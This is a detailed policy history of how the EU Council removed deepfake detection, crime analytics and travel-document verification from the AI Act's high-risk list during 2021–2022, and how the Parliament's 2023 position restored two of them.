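# The EU Council's deletion of three police and border uses from the AI Act's high-risk list

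## April 2021: the Commission's list of high-risk police and border uses

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, sets conditions for a longer list of uses that can endanger people's safety or rights, and leaves most other AI largely unregulated. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, the longer list included eleven entries for police and for migration and border authorities. The governments of the member states later deleted three of them: deepfake detection by police, crime analytics, and travel document checks. The redraft that the Council of the European Union (2021) circulated in November 2021 omitted crime analytics.

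In the EU, only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. Its draft goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Both can amend the draft, and they must agree on the same text. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the process as a mixture of formal stages and informal back-room compromise. The closed negotiations between the three institutions are called trilogues. The Commission proposed the AI Act as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

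### How the proposal sorted AI by risk

The European Commission's proposal, *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), sorted uses of AI by how much harm they can do. The Commission wanted to ban a few, among them social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. High-risk AI systems were the next category, and companies could sell them and authorities could use them only if they met a set of requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes (images, sound or video that falsely appear authentic) carried a lighter duty of disclosure. All other uses were covered only by voluntary codes of conduct. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the wording to a 2008 decision on product safety. Under the proposal, a program for police analysts would reach the market much as a toy does, after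 its maker had checked it, signed a declaration and attached the CE mark.

An AI system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be part of a product that already needed outside certification, such as a medical device, or its use could appear in Annex III, a list that the Commission grouped into eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice. A system with a listed use was automatically high-risk under Article 6(2), however small its part in the decision. The courts were the only area where the Commission excluded purely ancillary tasks, such as anonymising judgments.

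Whether a system was high-risk depended on the purpose its maker intended, so the same deepfake detector could be high-risk in a police laboratory but not in a newsroom. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) estimate in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that high-risk products make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

Article 7 let the Commission add uses to the list on its own, but only within the eight areas and only if they were at least as risky as those already listed. It did not let the Commission remove uses.

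### What a listing required

Suppose a company (the provider) sells passport-checking software to a border police force (the deployer, or "user" in the drafts). Before the sale, the company would have to set up a risk management system (Article 9). It would have to identify the harms the software could foreseeably cause, including through predictable misuse, reduce them by design where possible, and tell the police force about any remaining risk. It would also have to test the software against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. Its training and test data would have to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, and it would have to examine them for bias (Article 10). The data would presumably need to include enough genuine documents from each issuing country, including worn ones.

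Technical documentation had to show inspectors how the system met the requirements (Article 11). The software had to log events automatically while it ran, so that someone could later trace what it had done (Article 12). It also had to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider had to declare that level in the instructions, along with any known circumstances that might lower it (Articles 13 and 15). Article 14, on human oversight, required that the officer using the software be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. It also required measures against "automation bias", the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

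Under Article 43(2), providers of all the listed police and migration systems assessed conformity themselves through "internal control", checking their own quality management and documentation without an outside body. They then had to register each system in a public EU database, although for these systems the public entry would omit the instructions for use. After the sale, they had to keep monitoring performance and report serious incidents within 15 days.

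Any outside scrutiny came later. Each member state had to appoint a supervisor for police and border systems, either its data protection authority or the body that already oversaw the police or immigration service in question. Supervisors could inspect the training data and, where necessary, the source code. Listing a use as high-risk therefore led to a legal standard and documentation, but rather little independent checking before a system was used.

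The deployer's duties were lighter. Under Article 29 the border police would have to follow the instructions, ensure their input data were relevant, monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend it if it seemed to endanger people's rights. The article did not oblige them to tell a traveller that software had examined the passport. A police force that built its own tool took on the provider's duties too, but its technical documentation stayed on its premises, where only inspectors with security clearance could see it. For "exceptional reasons of public security", a supervisor could let an authority start using a system before the conformity assessment was complete.

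A company could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching the data rules, and up to €20 million or 4% for most other breaches. Each member state could decide whether to fine its public authorities. The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. Deployers would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

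Almost none of these obligations applied to a system that was not on the list. Its provider could sell it to the police without a risk management system, proof that the training data were representative, or an entry in the public database. The police had no duty under the Act to keep its logs. The disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes would not apply either, because a tool that examines documents or data does not converse with the public or generate content.

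Data protection law still applied, including the EU's directive on personal data in police work, but the Commission justified the new requirements by pointing to risks that existing law did not cover. Articles 65 and 67 of the proposal also let supervisors act against any AI system that put fundamental rights at risk, whether or not it was on the list. But supervisors would first have to learn of an unlisted system, which would not appear in the database or the incident reports.

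### Eleven entries and the reasons for them

Points 6 and 7 of Annex III held the entries for law enforcement and for migration, asylum and border control.

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| 6(a) | Assessing the risk that a person will offend, reoffend or become a victim of crime |
| 6(b) | Polygraphs and similar tools, and detecting a person's emotional state |
| 6(c) | Detecting deepfakes |
| 6(d) | Evaluating the reliability of evidence in an investigation or prosecution |
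| 6(e) | Predicting crimes from profiling, personality traits or past criminal behaviour |
| 6(f) | Profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime |
| 6(g) | Crime analytics regarding natural persons |
| 7(a) | Polygraphs and similar tools, and detecting emotional state, in migration and border control |
| 7(b) | Assessing the security, health or irregular-migration risk that a person poses |
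| 7(c) | Verifying travel documents and supporting papers |
| 7(d) | Helping to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits |

The Commission explained the police entries in recital 38, part of the preamble in which EU lawmakers state their reasons. It pointed to the imbalance of power between the police and the people they deal with, and noted that police use of AI can end in surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty. It warned that a system with poor training data or too little testing may single people out in a discriminatory or otherwise unjust way. It also warned that a system that is not sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented can hamper the right to a fair trial, the rights of the defence and the presumption of innocence. A defendant would struggle, for example, to contest a result that nobody can explain.

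In Recital 39, the Commission justified the migration entries by saying that people who apply for asylum or a visa, or who are at a border, are often particularly vulnerable, and that what happens to them depends on the authority's decision. It named the rights at stake as free movement, non-discrimination, private life and data protection, international protection and good administration.

These grounds match the criteria that Article 7 set for future additions to the list, which included whether people can avoid the outcome, how vulnerable they are and how easily the outcome can be reversed. The executive summary of the Commission's *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that certain AI systems may create new risks to safety and fundamental rights, and make existing risks more likely or more severe. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny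 Board gave the assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and approved a revised version in March 2021. The options ranged from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems only, so it had to justify every entry on the list.

The two recitals each give one argument for a whole area and then list the uses. Neither explains what is dangerous about detecting a deepfake or checking a passport in particular, and neither cites a case in which such a tool harmed anyone.

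### Travel documents, crime analytics and deepfakes

Point 7(c) covered systems that public authorities use to verify travel documents and "supporting documentation" and to detect forgeries "by checking their security features". Typically such a tool scans a document and compares its watermarks, holograms and printing with those of genuine specimens. The likely users are border guards, consular staff and asylum officials. If the software mistakes a damaged but genuine passport for a forgery, officers may question, detain or turn away its holder. An asylum seeker has more to lose, because a birth certificate wrongly flagged as forged can cast doubt on the rest of the applicant's account. Recital 39 contains no estimate of how often this happens, only the general point about vulnerability.

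Crime analytics, in point 6(g), is a broader and vaguer category. The Commission described systems that let police "search complex related and unrelated large data sets" from different sources and in different formats to find unknown patterns or hidden relationships. An analyst might combine phone records, bank transfers and vehicle registrations and use the software to find out who is connected to whom. There was demand for such tools. According to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the reasons for a reform of Europol, the EU's police agency, were that investigators' data had grown in size and complexity and that member states could not always detect cross-border links through their own analysis.

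An error here can be hard to see. Someone who once rented a flat to a suspect, or who has a recycled phone number, may be identified as a member of a network and come under surveillance without ever learning why. The entry applied only to analytics "regarding natural persons", so a map of burglaries by street would probably have fallen outside it. Recital 38 also excluded systems that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings. The entry overlapped with point 6(f), which separately covered profiling in criminal investigations, because a search that went on to evaluate a particular person's behaviour, reliability or movements was profiling.

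Point 6(c) listed deepfake detection by law enforcement authorities. A detector is usually a model trained on many genuine and manipulated images to find traces of manipulation, which are often invisible to the human eye. Investigators and forensic laboratories would use it on material such as a threatening voice message or a video that places a suspect at the scene. A detector that passes a fabricated video as genuine can help incriminate an innocent person, and one that flags a genuine video may deprive a defendant of an alibi. Somewhat oddly, the Commission classed police software for detecting deepfakes as high-risk but treated making a deepfake as a matter for disclosure. The reason, found in the recitals, is that the list was based on what the state might do to a person in reliance on the output.

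*Compliance Challenges in Forensic Image Analysis Under the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Lorch, Scheler and Riess, 2022) examines how the entry would have worked in a laboratory. The researchers, from computer security and criminal law at the university in Erlangen, Germany, concluded that AI-based image authentication for police was high-risk under two entries, deepfake detection and the evaluation of evidence. The two overlap because checking whether a video is fake is also a check on its reliability as evidence. Their other example, licence-plate recognition, was not named on the list, but they expected it to count as high-risk too because it helps to identify suspects.

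Lorch and colleagues thought the stakes began before trial, because a forensic clue early in an investigation can lead to further measures that restrict a suspect's fundamental rights. Such measures need a secure factual basis, which detectors could not reliably provide. Detectors are prone to wrong predictions on images unlike those in their training data, and police receive images from many sources. Compression and resizing also weaken the traces they rely on. Early results suggested that detectors tended to misclassify people with skin diseases or very smooth faces, the kind of bias that the data rules would have required a provider to look for.

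The deepfake detectors of 2022 were far from meeting the proposed duties. There were no standard protocols for testing AI, and an individual researcher probably could not assemble a complete and representative data set. On human oversight, the study's researchers reasoned that an officer can disregard a wrong output only if the officer can tell that it is wrong. A heat map of the pixels behind a verdict can help, because the result is suspect if the map points to the background when the detector should be examining the face. But the researchers doubted that such explanations were reliable for every prediction, and they knew of no deepfake detector that reported its own uncertainty.

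The two listings overlapped only partly, because point 6(d) applied only in the course of investigating or prosecuting a crime. The study had no reason to pursue this difference. A police force that ran a detector over viral videos to decide whether there was anything to investigate might have come under point 6(c) alone. A laboratory's authentication of a video for a prosecutor would remain on the list under point 6(d) even without point 6(c).

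## November 2021 to December 2022: how the Council deleted three uses

The Council adopted its negotiating position, known as a general approach, in December 2022 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022, document 14954/22). Points 6(c), 6(g) and 7(c) of Annex III in that document contain only the word "deleted". Member states take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the government in the chair, called the Presidency, rewrites a proposed law until the others can accept it. Slovenia produced a partial redraft of the AI Act in November 2021, France completed it in June 2022, and the Czech Republic then wrote three more drafts and the final version.

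Most of the work took place in a working party on telecommunications. Interior and justice ministries mostly had to send their views through its delegates, although Slovenia held an online workshop on their concerns in September 2021 and France invited their officials to a separate meeting in April 2022.

### When each entry disappeared

| Date | Draft | Effect on the three entries |
|---|---|---|
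| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian partial draft | Deletion of crime analytics |
| 4 April 2022 | French paper on police and migration | Apparently a shorter travel-document entry |
| 15 June 2022 | French consolidated draft | No change in the cover note |
| 15 July 2022 | Second draft (Czech) | Deletion of deepfake detection; possibly of travel documents |
| September 2022 | Third draft, in two parts | Possibly deletion of travel documents |
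| 19 October 2022 | Fourth draft | No change in the cover note |
| 25 November 2022 | Final version | All three absent |

Of the three deletions, that of crime analytics is the easiest to place in time. The Slovenian Presidency reported in the cover note to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) that it had deleted the entry from point 6. It had worked from the written comments of 18 member states and from discussions in the Council.

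Plain-text copies of that draft are misleading, however, because the Presidency marked its deletions with strikethrough, which is lost in conversion. Point 6(g) therefore looks as if it was kept. Elsewhere in the annex, old and new wording run together, as in "intended to assist be used by a judicial authority".

The record on travel documents is similarly confusing. In the Council of the EU's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), a paper on the police and migration provisions, the French Presidency explained a "suppression du point 7 c)" (deletion of point 7(c)), which seems to mean that the whole entry was removed. But France said the reference to detecting non-authentic documents was redundant because the verification of authenticity, mentioned earlier in the same sentence, already covered it. This explanation makes sense only if the earlier part of the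 sentence stayed. When the Council circulated France's consolidated draft in June, the cover note listed no change to Annex III.

The Council's next draft, the first under the Czech Presidency, is dated 15 July 2022. The news site Euractiv saw a copy. Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk* relays Euractiv's account that the Czechs had removed deepfake detection, biometric categorisation, environmental protection and pollution control. These removals are not directly comparable with the three deletions of December, because the Council counted the December deletions against the Commission's proposal, whereas the July removals included, for instance, pollution control, which Slovenia had added after that proposal.

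Biometric Update's article does not mention travel documents, but it is a short press account of a long draft, so the omission is weak evidence that the entry was still there. The cover note to the October draft lists that draft's changes to Annex III, and travel documents are not among them. The Czech Presidency therefore very probably deleted the entry in July, in September or in the final text that it put to ambassadors in November.

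### What the ministers adopted

In the cover note to document 14954/22, the Council counted three deletions and two additions: critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance. It described the changes to other entries as fine-tuning. Both additions date from the Slovenian draft, but the Czech Presidency had to reinsert insurance in October. PYMNTS (2022), a business news site, reported that the choice of insurance uses was a heated topic in the Council and was adjusted one last time just before the ambassadors met.

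The Council kept eight of the eleven police and migration entries. The five police entries covered individual risk assessment, polygraphs and emotion detection, evaluating the reliability of evidence, crime prediction, and profiling. The three entries for migration and border authorities covered polygraphs and emotion detection, risk assessment, and the examination of applications.

The Council widened these entries to include systems that someone else uses on an authority's behalf. In the entry on asylum and visa applications, it also replaced systems that "assist" the authorities in examining applications with systems that the authorities use "to examine" them. This small change in wording could matter for software that checks a single supporting document.

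The member states' ambassadors examined the text on 18 November 2022 and unanimously agreed to send it to ministers without changes. Telecommunications ministers adopted it on 6 December. The ambassadors were agreeing to a package of some two hundred pages, so their unanimity is weak evidence of what any government thought of a particular deletion.

In the Council of the EU's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, spoke of "a delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. The release covers changes to the definition of AI, the classification rules and police confidentiality, but does not mention the three deletions. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary for criminal lawyers by Pingen (2023), also omits them, so readers had to find them in the Council's text itself.

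### The reasons on record

Even there, the deletions appear in a bracket, with no reason given. The nearest thing to an explanation is in the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which the incoming Czech Presidency wrote in June. According to the paper, some member states feared that the "broad terms" of Annex III would cover systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. Some had called for a list of clearly defined and identifiable uses, based on impact assessment. The complaint had some merit, since the Commission had justified its police and migration entries by area rather than individually.

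The Czech Presidency offered governments four options: keep the list, delete uses, add uses, or sharpen the wording. For the last three, it asked, "which ones and why?" It later reported that it had taken up the options with the widest support in the debate of 5 July. Some governments presumably named uses and gave reasons, but the Presidency did not include those reasons in its cover notes.

The written comments are not much easier to interpret. Delegations filled in a table with the draft in one column and space beside it for new wording and remarks. One such table, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), includes a proposal to add "cybersecurity" to the first recital, but many of its rows have no entry. A missing entry may mean agreement, indifference or a lack of time.

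The doubts in the options paper could explain the deletion of deepfake detection, which followed within weeks. They explain the deletion of crime analytics less well, because Slovenia had deleted that entry seven months before the paper. The same doubts may already have been circulating in 2021, but Slovenia did not cite them. For travel documents, the only specific reason on record is France's point that a phrase was redundant, which cannot justify removing the whole use.

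The known government positions concerned other parts of the text. Biometric Update reported that the only vocal opponent at the meeting on the July draft was the Netherlands, whose representative found the new definition of AI not concrete enough. France wanted the list cut further for critical infrastructure. The same report raised the possibility that exempted areas, such as biometric categorisation, could serve as bargaining chips in the later negotiations with the Parliament. Nothing links this to deepfakes or passports, but if the Council had the same plan for the police uses, it may have deleted entries that it was willing to restore in exchange for concessions.

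Another possible motive is the convenience of the police. In document 14954/22 the Council said that it wanted "flexibility" for law enforcement and protection for confidential operational data, but it gave this as its reason for changing the rules on listed systems. Euractiv reported in *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* that the United States thought many of its agencies would probably stop sharing in high-risk areas rather than risk wider disclosure of closely held methods. That is an argument for a short list of police uses. The American paper also endorsed the Czech approach to classification, so it must date from after Slovenia deleted crime analytics.

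### The best case for each deletion

No Presidency published an argument for removing any of the three entries. Any reconstruction of the reasons has to start from the entries' wording and the general complaints about the list.

The obvious argument against listing crime analytics is that the category is vague. Police have long used software to search large data sets for links between people, and it is hard to separate ordinary database work from the discovery of "hidden relationships". The draft definition of AI in 2021 was also so broad that many governments thought it might cover simple software. The most sensitive cases, in which software evaluates a person's behaviour or reliability, remained on the list as profiling. In other cases, the software produces leads that an investigator still has to check.

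This is a reasonable argument for rewriting the entry, but a weaker one for deleting it. A system that places someone in a suspect's network without evaluating any of that person's characteristics may not be profiling. In 2022 the Council also narrowed the definition of AI to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which answered part of the objection about simple software, but it did not reconsider the entry afterwards.

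The main argument for deleting deepfake detection is that the entry on the reliability of evidence already covers detectors that police use in an investigation. Detectors also examine files rather than people, and they can protect innocent people from fabricated evidence. The requirements might have delayed useful tools, since the detectors of 2022 were far from meeting them, but this is a weak reason for the deletion because a forensic laboratory would face the same requirements under the entry that stayed. If the two entries overlap as much as they seem to, the deletion reduced the police's obligations only modestly.

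Travel-document verification looks like the most technical of the three uses. A government might reasonably have thought it was more like a banknote scanner than a polygraph, because the software does not estimate whether the traveller is dangerous or honest, and an officer can often check the result with a lamp, a magnifier or a call to the issuing authority.

No other entry clearly covers travel-document checks. A check during an asylum or visa procedure might count as part of examining the application, although the Council's change from "assist" to "examine" makes that less certain. An ordinary border crossing involves no such application. Deleting the travel-document entry therefore probably removed more from the Act than deleting the deepfake-detection entry did, at least where the police use detectors on evidence.

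All three tools sort documents or data, while most of the entries that stayed concern judgements about a person. This difference may explain the deletions, but that is an inference, and the entry on the reliability of evidence, which stayed, does not fit it.

### The accessory test and later changes to the list

The Council also narrowed the high-risk category without deleting uses. Under the Commission's proposal, a system with a listed use was high-risk regardless of how much its output mattered. The Czech options paper proposed that a system that took a decision by itself would always be high-risk, while one that supplied information to a human would be high-risk only if the information could lead to a significant risk. The paper based this approach on international guidance on medical software, which already graded programs by the significance of the information they provide.

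In July the Presidency turned this into a rule about whether the output was "purely accessory" to the decision, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission’s powers*. How immediately the output took effect also mattered in that version. The September draft dropped Article 6(3)(a), apparently the part about immediate effect, and the general approach kept the accessory test. The Commission would be able to specify in implementing acts what "purely accessory" meant for the different uses.

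Under a recital in the general approach, profiling individuals should not normally count as accessory, but translating text for information or managing documents might. A program that rates a suspect's reliability would therefore stay high-risk even if a detective made the final decision, while one that only files the detective's reports would not.

Governments and companies disagreed about how much effect the test would have. In comments on the third draft collected by the Council of the European Union, one delegation strongly supported removing Article 6(3)(a), warning that systems that only provide input for a human decision-maker include some of the most problematic cases for fundamental rights. The industry *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) warned instead that the test might have no effect, because any listed system with any influence on a human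 decision could still count as high-risk.

The accessory test weakens the case for the three deletions. Even if the entries had stayed on the list, the provider of a passport scanner or deepfake detector that contributed next to nothing to a decision could have escaped the requirements under that test. The deletions therefore mattered in practice mainly for tools whose output does affect what an officer decides. In the deletions' defence, a provider can check a list more easily than it can judge how much its product influences someone else's decisions, and the test did not yet exist when Slovenia deleted crime analytics.

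The Council's general approach also let the Commission remove uses from the list, after some governments complained that it would only be able to add them. It set conditions for removals that were meant to protect fundamental rights, and required the Commission to review the list every 24 months. In principle the Commission could also have put the three uses back if it found them as risky as those still listed. The Council published no assessment of its own deletions.

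### Exemptions for sensitive operational data

The police uses that stayed on the list also lost some of the Commission's safeguards. In April 2022 France proposed that providers' monitoring of their systems after sale should not affect the confidentiality of police information. It also proposed letting police start using a high-risk system in an urgent case and ask for authorisation afterwards. On 23 September the Council circulated the second part of the third draft, in which the Czech Presidency had added exemptions for "sensitive operational data" to six provisions.

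Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, went through the exemptions article by article in *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology*. Deployers must warn the provider if they suspect a system of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights, but the police could leave sensitive operational data out of the warning (Article 29(4)). Supervisors could leave it out when telling the Commission that they had allowed a system into use before its conformity assessment (Article 47(2)). Providers would not receive it for their monitoring after sale (Article 61(2)), and a similar exception applied when authorities exchanged information (Article 70(2)). The other two exemptions concerned public reports on regulatory sandboxes, where companies and authorities test new systems under supervision.

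Statewatch's main objection was that nobody could tell how far the exemptions went. It asked what counted as sensitive operational data, and whether the term covered only the data or also the algorithms and systems that use it. This matters if, for example, software for evaluating evidence wrongly marks a genuine recording as manipulated. The police have good reason not to send a recording from a live investigation to a private company, since it might identify a witness or an informant. But without the recording, or at least a description of what was unusual about it, the company may be unable to find the fault, and other forces will keep using the same software.

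The October draft went further by extending an exception from the "four-eyes" rule to law enforcement and immigration authorities. The rule requires two people to separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The draft also exempted high-risk police, migration and border systems from registration in the EU database. In April, France had proposed registering these systems but withholding their instructions and the specific context and conditions of their use. Under the October draft, police systems on the high-risk list would be left out of the public database, as unlisted ones were, but their providers would still have to meet the requirements on data, testing and human oversight.

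## December 2022 to June 2023: objections from civil society and the Parliament's list

Critics of the general approach wrote mostly about registration, biometric identification and national security, and said little about the three deletions. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decision-making, published *How the German government decided not to protect people against the risks of AI* (2022) while ministers met in Brussels to adopt the text. The group accused the ministers of granting "lavish exemptions" to security agencies, and the German government of breaking the promises on fundamental rights in its coalition agreement.

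AlgorithmWatch had wanted the public database to cover more than the Commission proposed. A provider's entry describes a product, but the risk can be much higher depending on how a particular authority uses it. The Council instead removed police, migration and border systems from the database. According to AlgorithmWatch, Germany had called for looser rules in these areas shortly before the October draft, and sources in government and parliament traced the demand to the interior ministry under Nancy Faeser.

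Even if those sources were right, German pressure cannot explain all three deletions. Slovenia deleted crime analytics on 29 November 2021, nine days before the German government that AlgorithmWatch was criticising took office. Deepfake detection was deleted in July 2022, some months before the October draft. German pressure might explain only the deletion of travel-document checks, which is harder to date.

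AlgorithmWatch's general argument applies to the deleted uses. The group argued that standards should be especially high in policing and migration because the people affected have fewer means of defending themselves and often already face discrimination. A traveller whose passport a scanner wrongly rejects is in that position, as is someone whom software wrongly links to a criminal network.

### Objections to the exemptions, and to the list

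The most detailed criticism came from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe’s AI Bulletin*, went through the Council's changes for police and migration authorities one by one. They objected to the wider permission for live facial recognition, the exemption from registration, and testing AI on people without their informed consent. They also objected that police could, in exceptional circumstances, use a system before its conformity assessment and without a judge's approval.

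On Annex III, Ceraulo and Reis discussed only the accessory test, under which a listed system escapes the requirements if its output hardly matters to the decision. They did not mention that the Council had removed three uses from the list. They also overstated one of the exemptions for sensitive operational data, under which the police would still have had to warn a provider about a dangerous system.

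European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, had raised similar concerns about the earlier Slovenian draft, which deleted crime analytics. EDRi's *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights* criticises loopholes for high-risk AI "when used by the state", but welcomes the draft's extension of the ban on social scoring to private companies. A year after the general approach, Access Now, EDRi and other groups were still asking governments to avoid "arbitrary exemptions" for national security, migration control and law enforcement in *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023). The signatories included the Border Violence Monitoring Network and Amnesty.

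Groups campaigning on migration made more specific demands about the list, but mainly about uses that the Commission had never included. Ceraulo and Reis credit "extensive pressure from civil society" for the Parliament's decision to add border surveillance and migration forecasting. Campaigners may have considered these uses more dangerous than passport scanners. They may also have overlooked the deletions, which the Council's press release did not mention.

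Statewatch's later *Automating Authority* supports the suspicion that police interests shaped the Council's text. It reports that the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for exemptions in May 2022, while the European Clearing Board, an informal body of senior officers, lobbied out of public view. An internal document that Statewatch obtained credits the board's work with "important changes in the Council position", including changes to the definition of AI, the classification of systems, remote biometrics and the publication of police systems.

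"Classification" could refer to the accessory test, the deletions or both. The document is also a lobby's account of its own success, which the lobby had reason to exaggerate. It makes it likely that police influenced the general approach, but doesn't link that influence to any of the three entries.

BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, by contrast, thought that the high-risk categories were still too wide, though it congratulated the Council on avoiding a blanket classification. It wrote that Annex III left too much room for interpretation and offered "no clear methodology" for deciding what was high-risk. It also worried that companies would have to wait for the Commission to settle the classification in an implementing act.

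BusinessEurope's objection that the list overlapped with product safety laws has no bearing on the police, because those laws hardly apply to software for searching phone records. Its objection to the Council's method is stronger, and civil society could have made it too. The Council had removed three uses and added two without publishing a test that would explain why, for example, a passport scanner was less risky than software for pricing life insurance.

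### The Parliament's list of 14 June 2023

The Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Parliament restored two of the three uses that the Council had deleted but, like the Council, deleted the third, deepfake detection.

Negotiators worked from a table with four columns, for the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position and a draft agreement. In the version the Council of the EU circulated in September 2023, crime analytics is in row 830 and travel-document verification in row 834. In both rows, the Parliament's column repeats the Commission's entry with additions, the Council's column contains only the word "deleted", and the draft agreement column is blank. Both rows are marked red, the colour for points the negotiators had put off.

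*EU AI Act* (Digital Watch, 2023), a comparison of the three institutions' texts on a digital policy website, shows the entry on deepfake detection as "deleted" by both the Parliament and the Council. The table below compares the two positions on all eleven police and migration entries and on the Parliament's two additions.

| Entry | Use | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
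| 6(a) | Individual risk of offending or becoming a victim | Kept | Deleted |
| 6(b) | Police polygraphs and emotion detection | Kept | Polygraphs only |
| 6(c) | Deepfake detection | Deleted | Deleted |
| 6(d) | Reliability of evidence | Kept | Kept |
| 6(e) | Crime prediction | Kept | Deleted |
| 6(f) | Profiling in investigations | Kept | Kept |
| 6(g) | Crime analytics | Deleted | Kept |
| 7(a) | Polygraphs and emotion detection in migration | Kept | Polygraphs only |
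| 7(b) | Risk posed by a person entering the EU | Kept | Kept |
| 7(c) | Travel-document verification | Deleted | Kept |
| 7(d) | Asylum, visa and residence applications | Kept | Kept, with assessment of evidence |
| 7(da) | Border surveillance to detect or identify people | Not listed | Added |
| 7(db) | Forecasting migration and border crossings | Not listed | Added |

The Parliament's deletions from the high-risk list could make the law stricter, because some deleted uses were to be banned instead. It removed crime prediction because it wanted to ban predictive policing, which its summary describes as systems based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. The deletion of individual risk assessment was largely part of the same change, but the Commission's entry had also covered a person's risk of becoming a victim, which the summary does not mention when describing the ban. The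 Parliament also moved emotion recognition by police and border authorities from the list to the bans.

The Parliament deleted deepfake detection from the high-risk list without adding a corresponding ban. It gave no reason in the amendment, and the official summary of its position does not mention the deletion. The most likely explanation is that the use overlapped with the entry on the reliability of evidence, which the Parliament kept and extended.

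The Parliament also deleted the entry on deepfake detection, though it wanted tighter limits on the police than the Council did in almost every other respect. It had little reason to do the police a favour, which suggests that the Council, too, could have deleted the entry for drafting reasons alone.

### What the Parliament changed in the entries it kept

For crime analytics and travel documents, the Parliament kept the Commission's description of the technology but widened the group of users. The entries now covered systems used "by or on behalf of" the authorities, which would include those used by a contractor running an analysis for a police force. They also covered systems used by EU agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex.

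The agencies matter because they already work with large collections of data. Statewatch reports that Europol stores vast amounts of data from police forces, private companies and the web, and is adopting machine learning to analyse it. Frontex is developing new systems to collect and analyse data. The Parliament also raised the maximum fine for an EU body that breaches most of the requirements from €250,000 to €750,000.

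The Parliament answered only part of the complaint that Annex III was too vague. It asked the Commission for guidelines, with examples, on when a listed system would pose a significant risk of harm. It also wanted the AI Office, a new EU body it proposed, to develop a method for evaluating risk and adding systems to the list. But the wording on crime analytics was as broad in 2023 as it had been in 2021, so it would not have satisfied a government that had found it too broad.

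The line between crime analytics and the proposed ban would also have been hard to apply. Suppose a program searches phone records and bank transfers and finds that a man is in regular contact with three suspected burglars. Under the Parliament's text, that is crime analytics, which the police could use if the system met the high-risk requirements. If the program then predicts from his profile that he will commit a burglary, it falls under the ban. A single product might do both, depending on which functions the police switch on.

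The Parliament's change to the entry on asylum and visa applications also affects document checks, because the amended entry covers systems that help examine applications and assess "the veracity of evidence" in relation to them. Software that tests whether an applicant's birth certificate is genuine would fit this description, even without a separate entry for travel documents. A passport check at an ordinary border crossing would still need the travel-document entry to count as high-risk. By September 2023 the negotiators had provisionally agreed on most of the Parliament's wording for the asylum and visa entry, with "reliability" in place of "veracity".

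The Parliament added two uses to the migration list. The first is border surveillance, which covers systems that monitor or process data to detect, recognise or identify people. The second is forecasting migration movements and border crossings. This is unusual for Annex III, because a forecast of how many people will arrive next month does not single anyone out. The Parliament was therefore willing to list a use for its effect on groups, which makes it harder to argue that a tool is low-risk merely because it examines data or documents rather than judging a person.

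A system on the Parliament's list was high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. In September 2023, according to the Council's note to ambassadors, the Parliament was asking for providers to have more freedom than the draft compromise gave them to decide that their own listed systems were not high-risk. A company selling passport scanners might have used that freedom.

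The Parliament attached more consequences to high-risk status than the Commission had. Ceraulo and Reis describe a duty on deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, including the potential harm to marginalised groups. People would also have a right to an explanation of decisions based on the system's output if those decisions affected, for example, their fundamental rights. Because of the Parliament's deletion, neither these new safeguards nor the old ones would apply to deepfake detectors outside the evidence entry.

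The Parliament also wanted the rules to apply to systems already in use. The Commission had proposed to leave most existing high-risk systems alone until their design or purpose changed significantly, so a border force could have kept an old document scanner for years without meeting any of the requirements. The Parliament gave public authorities and their suppliers two years from the Act's entry into force to comply, and four years for AI components of the EU's large migration and police databases.

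### Crime analytics before the German Constitutional Court

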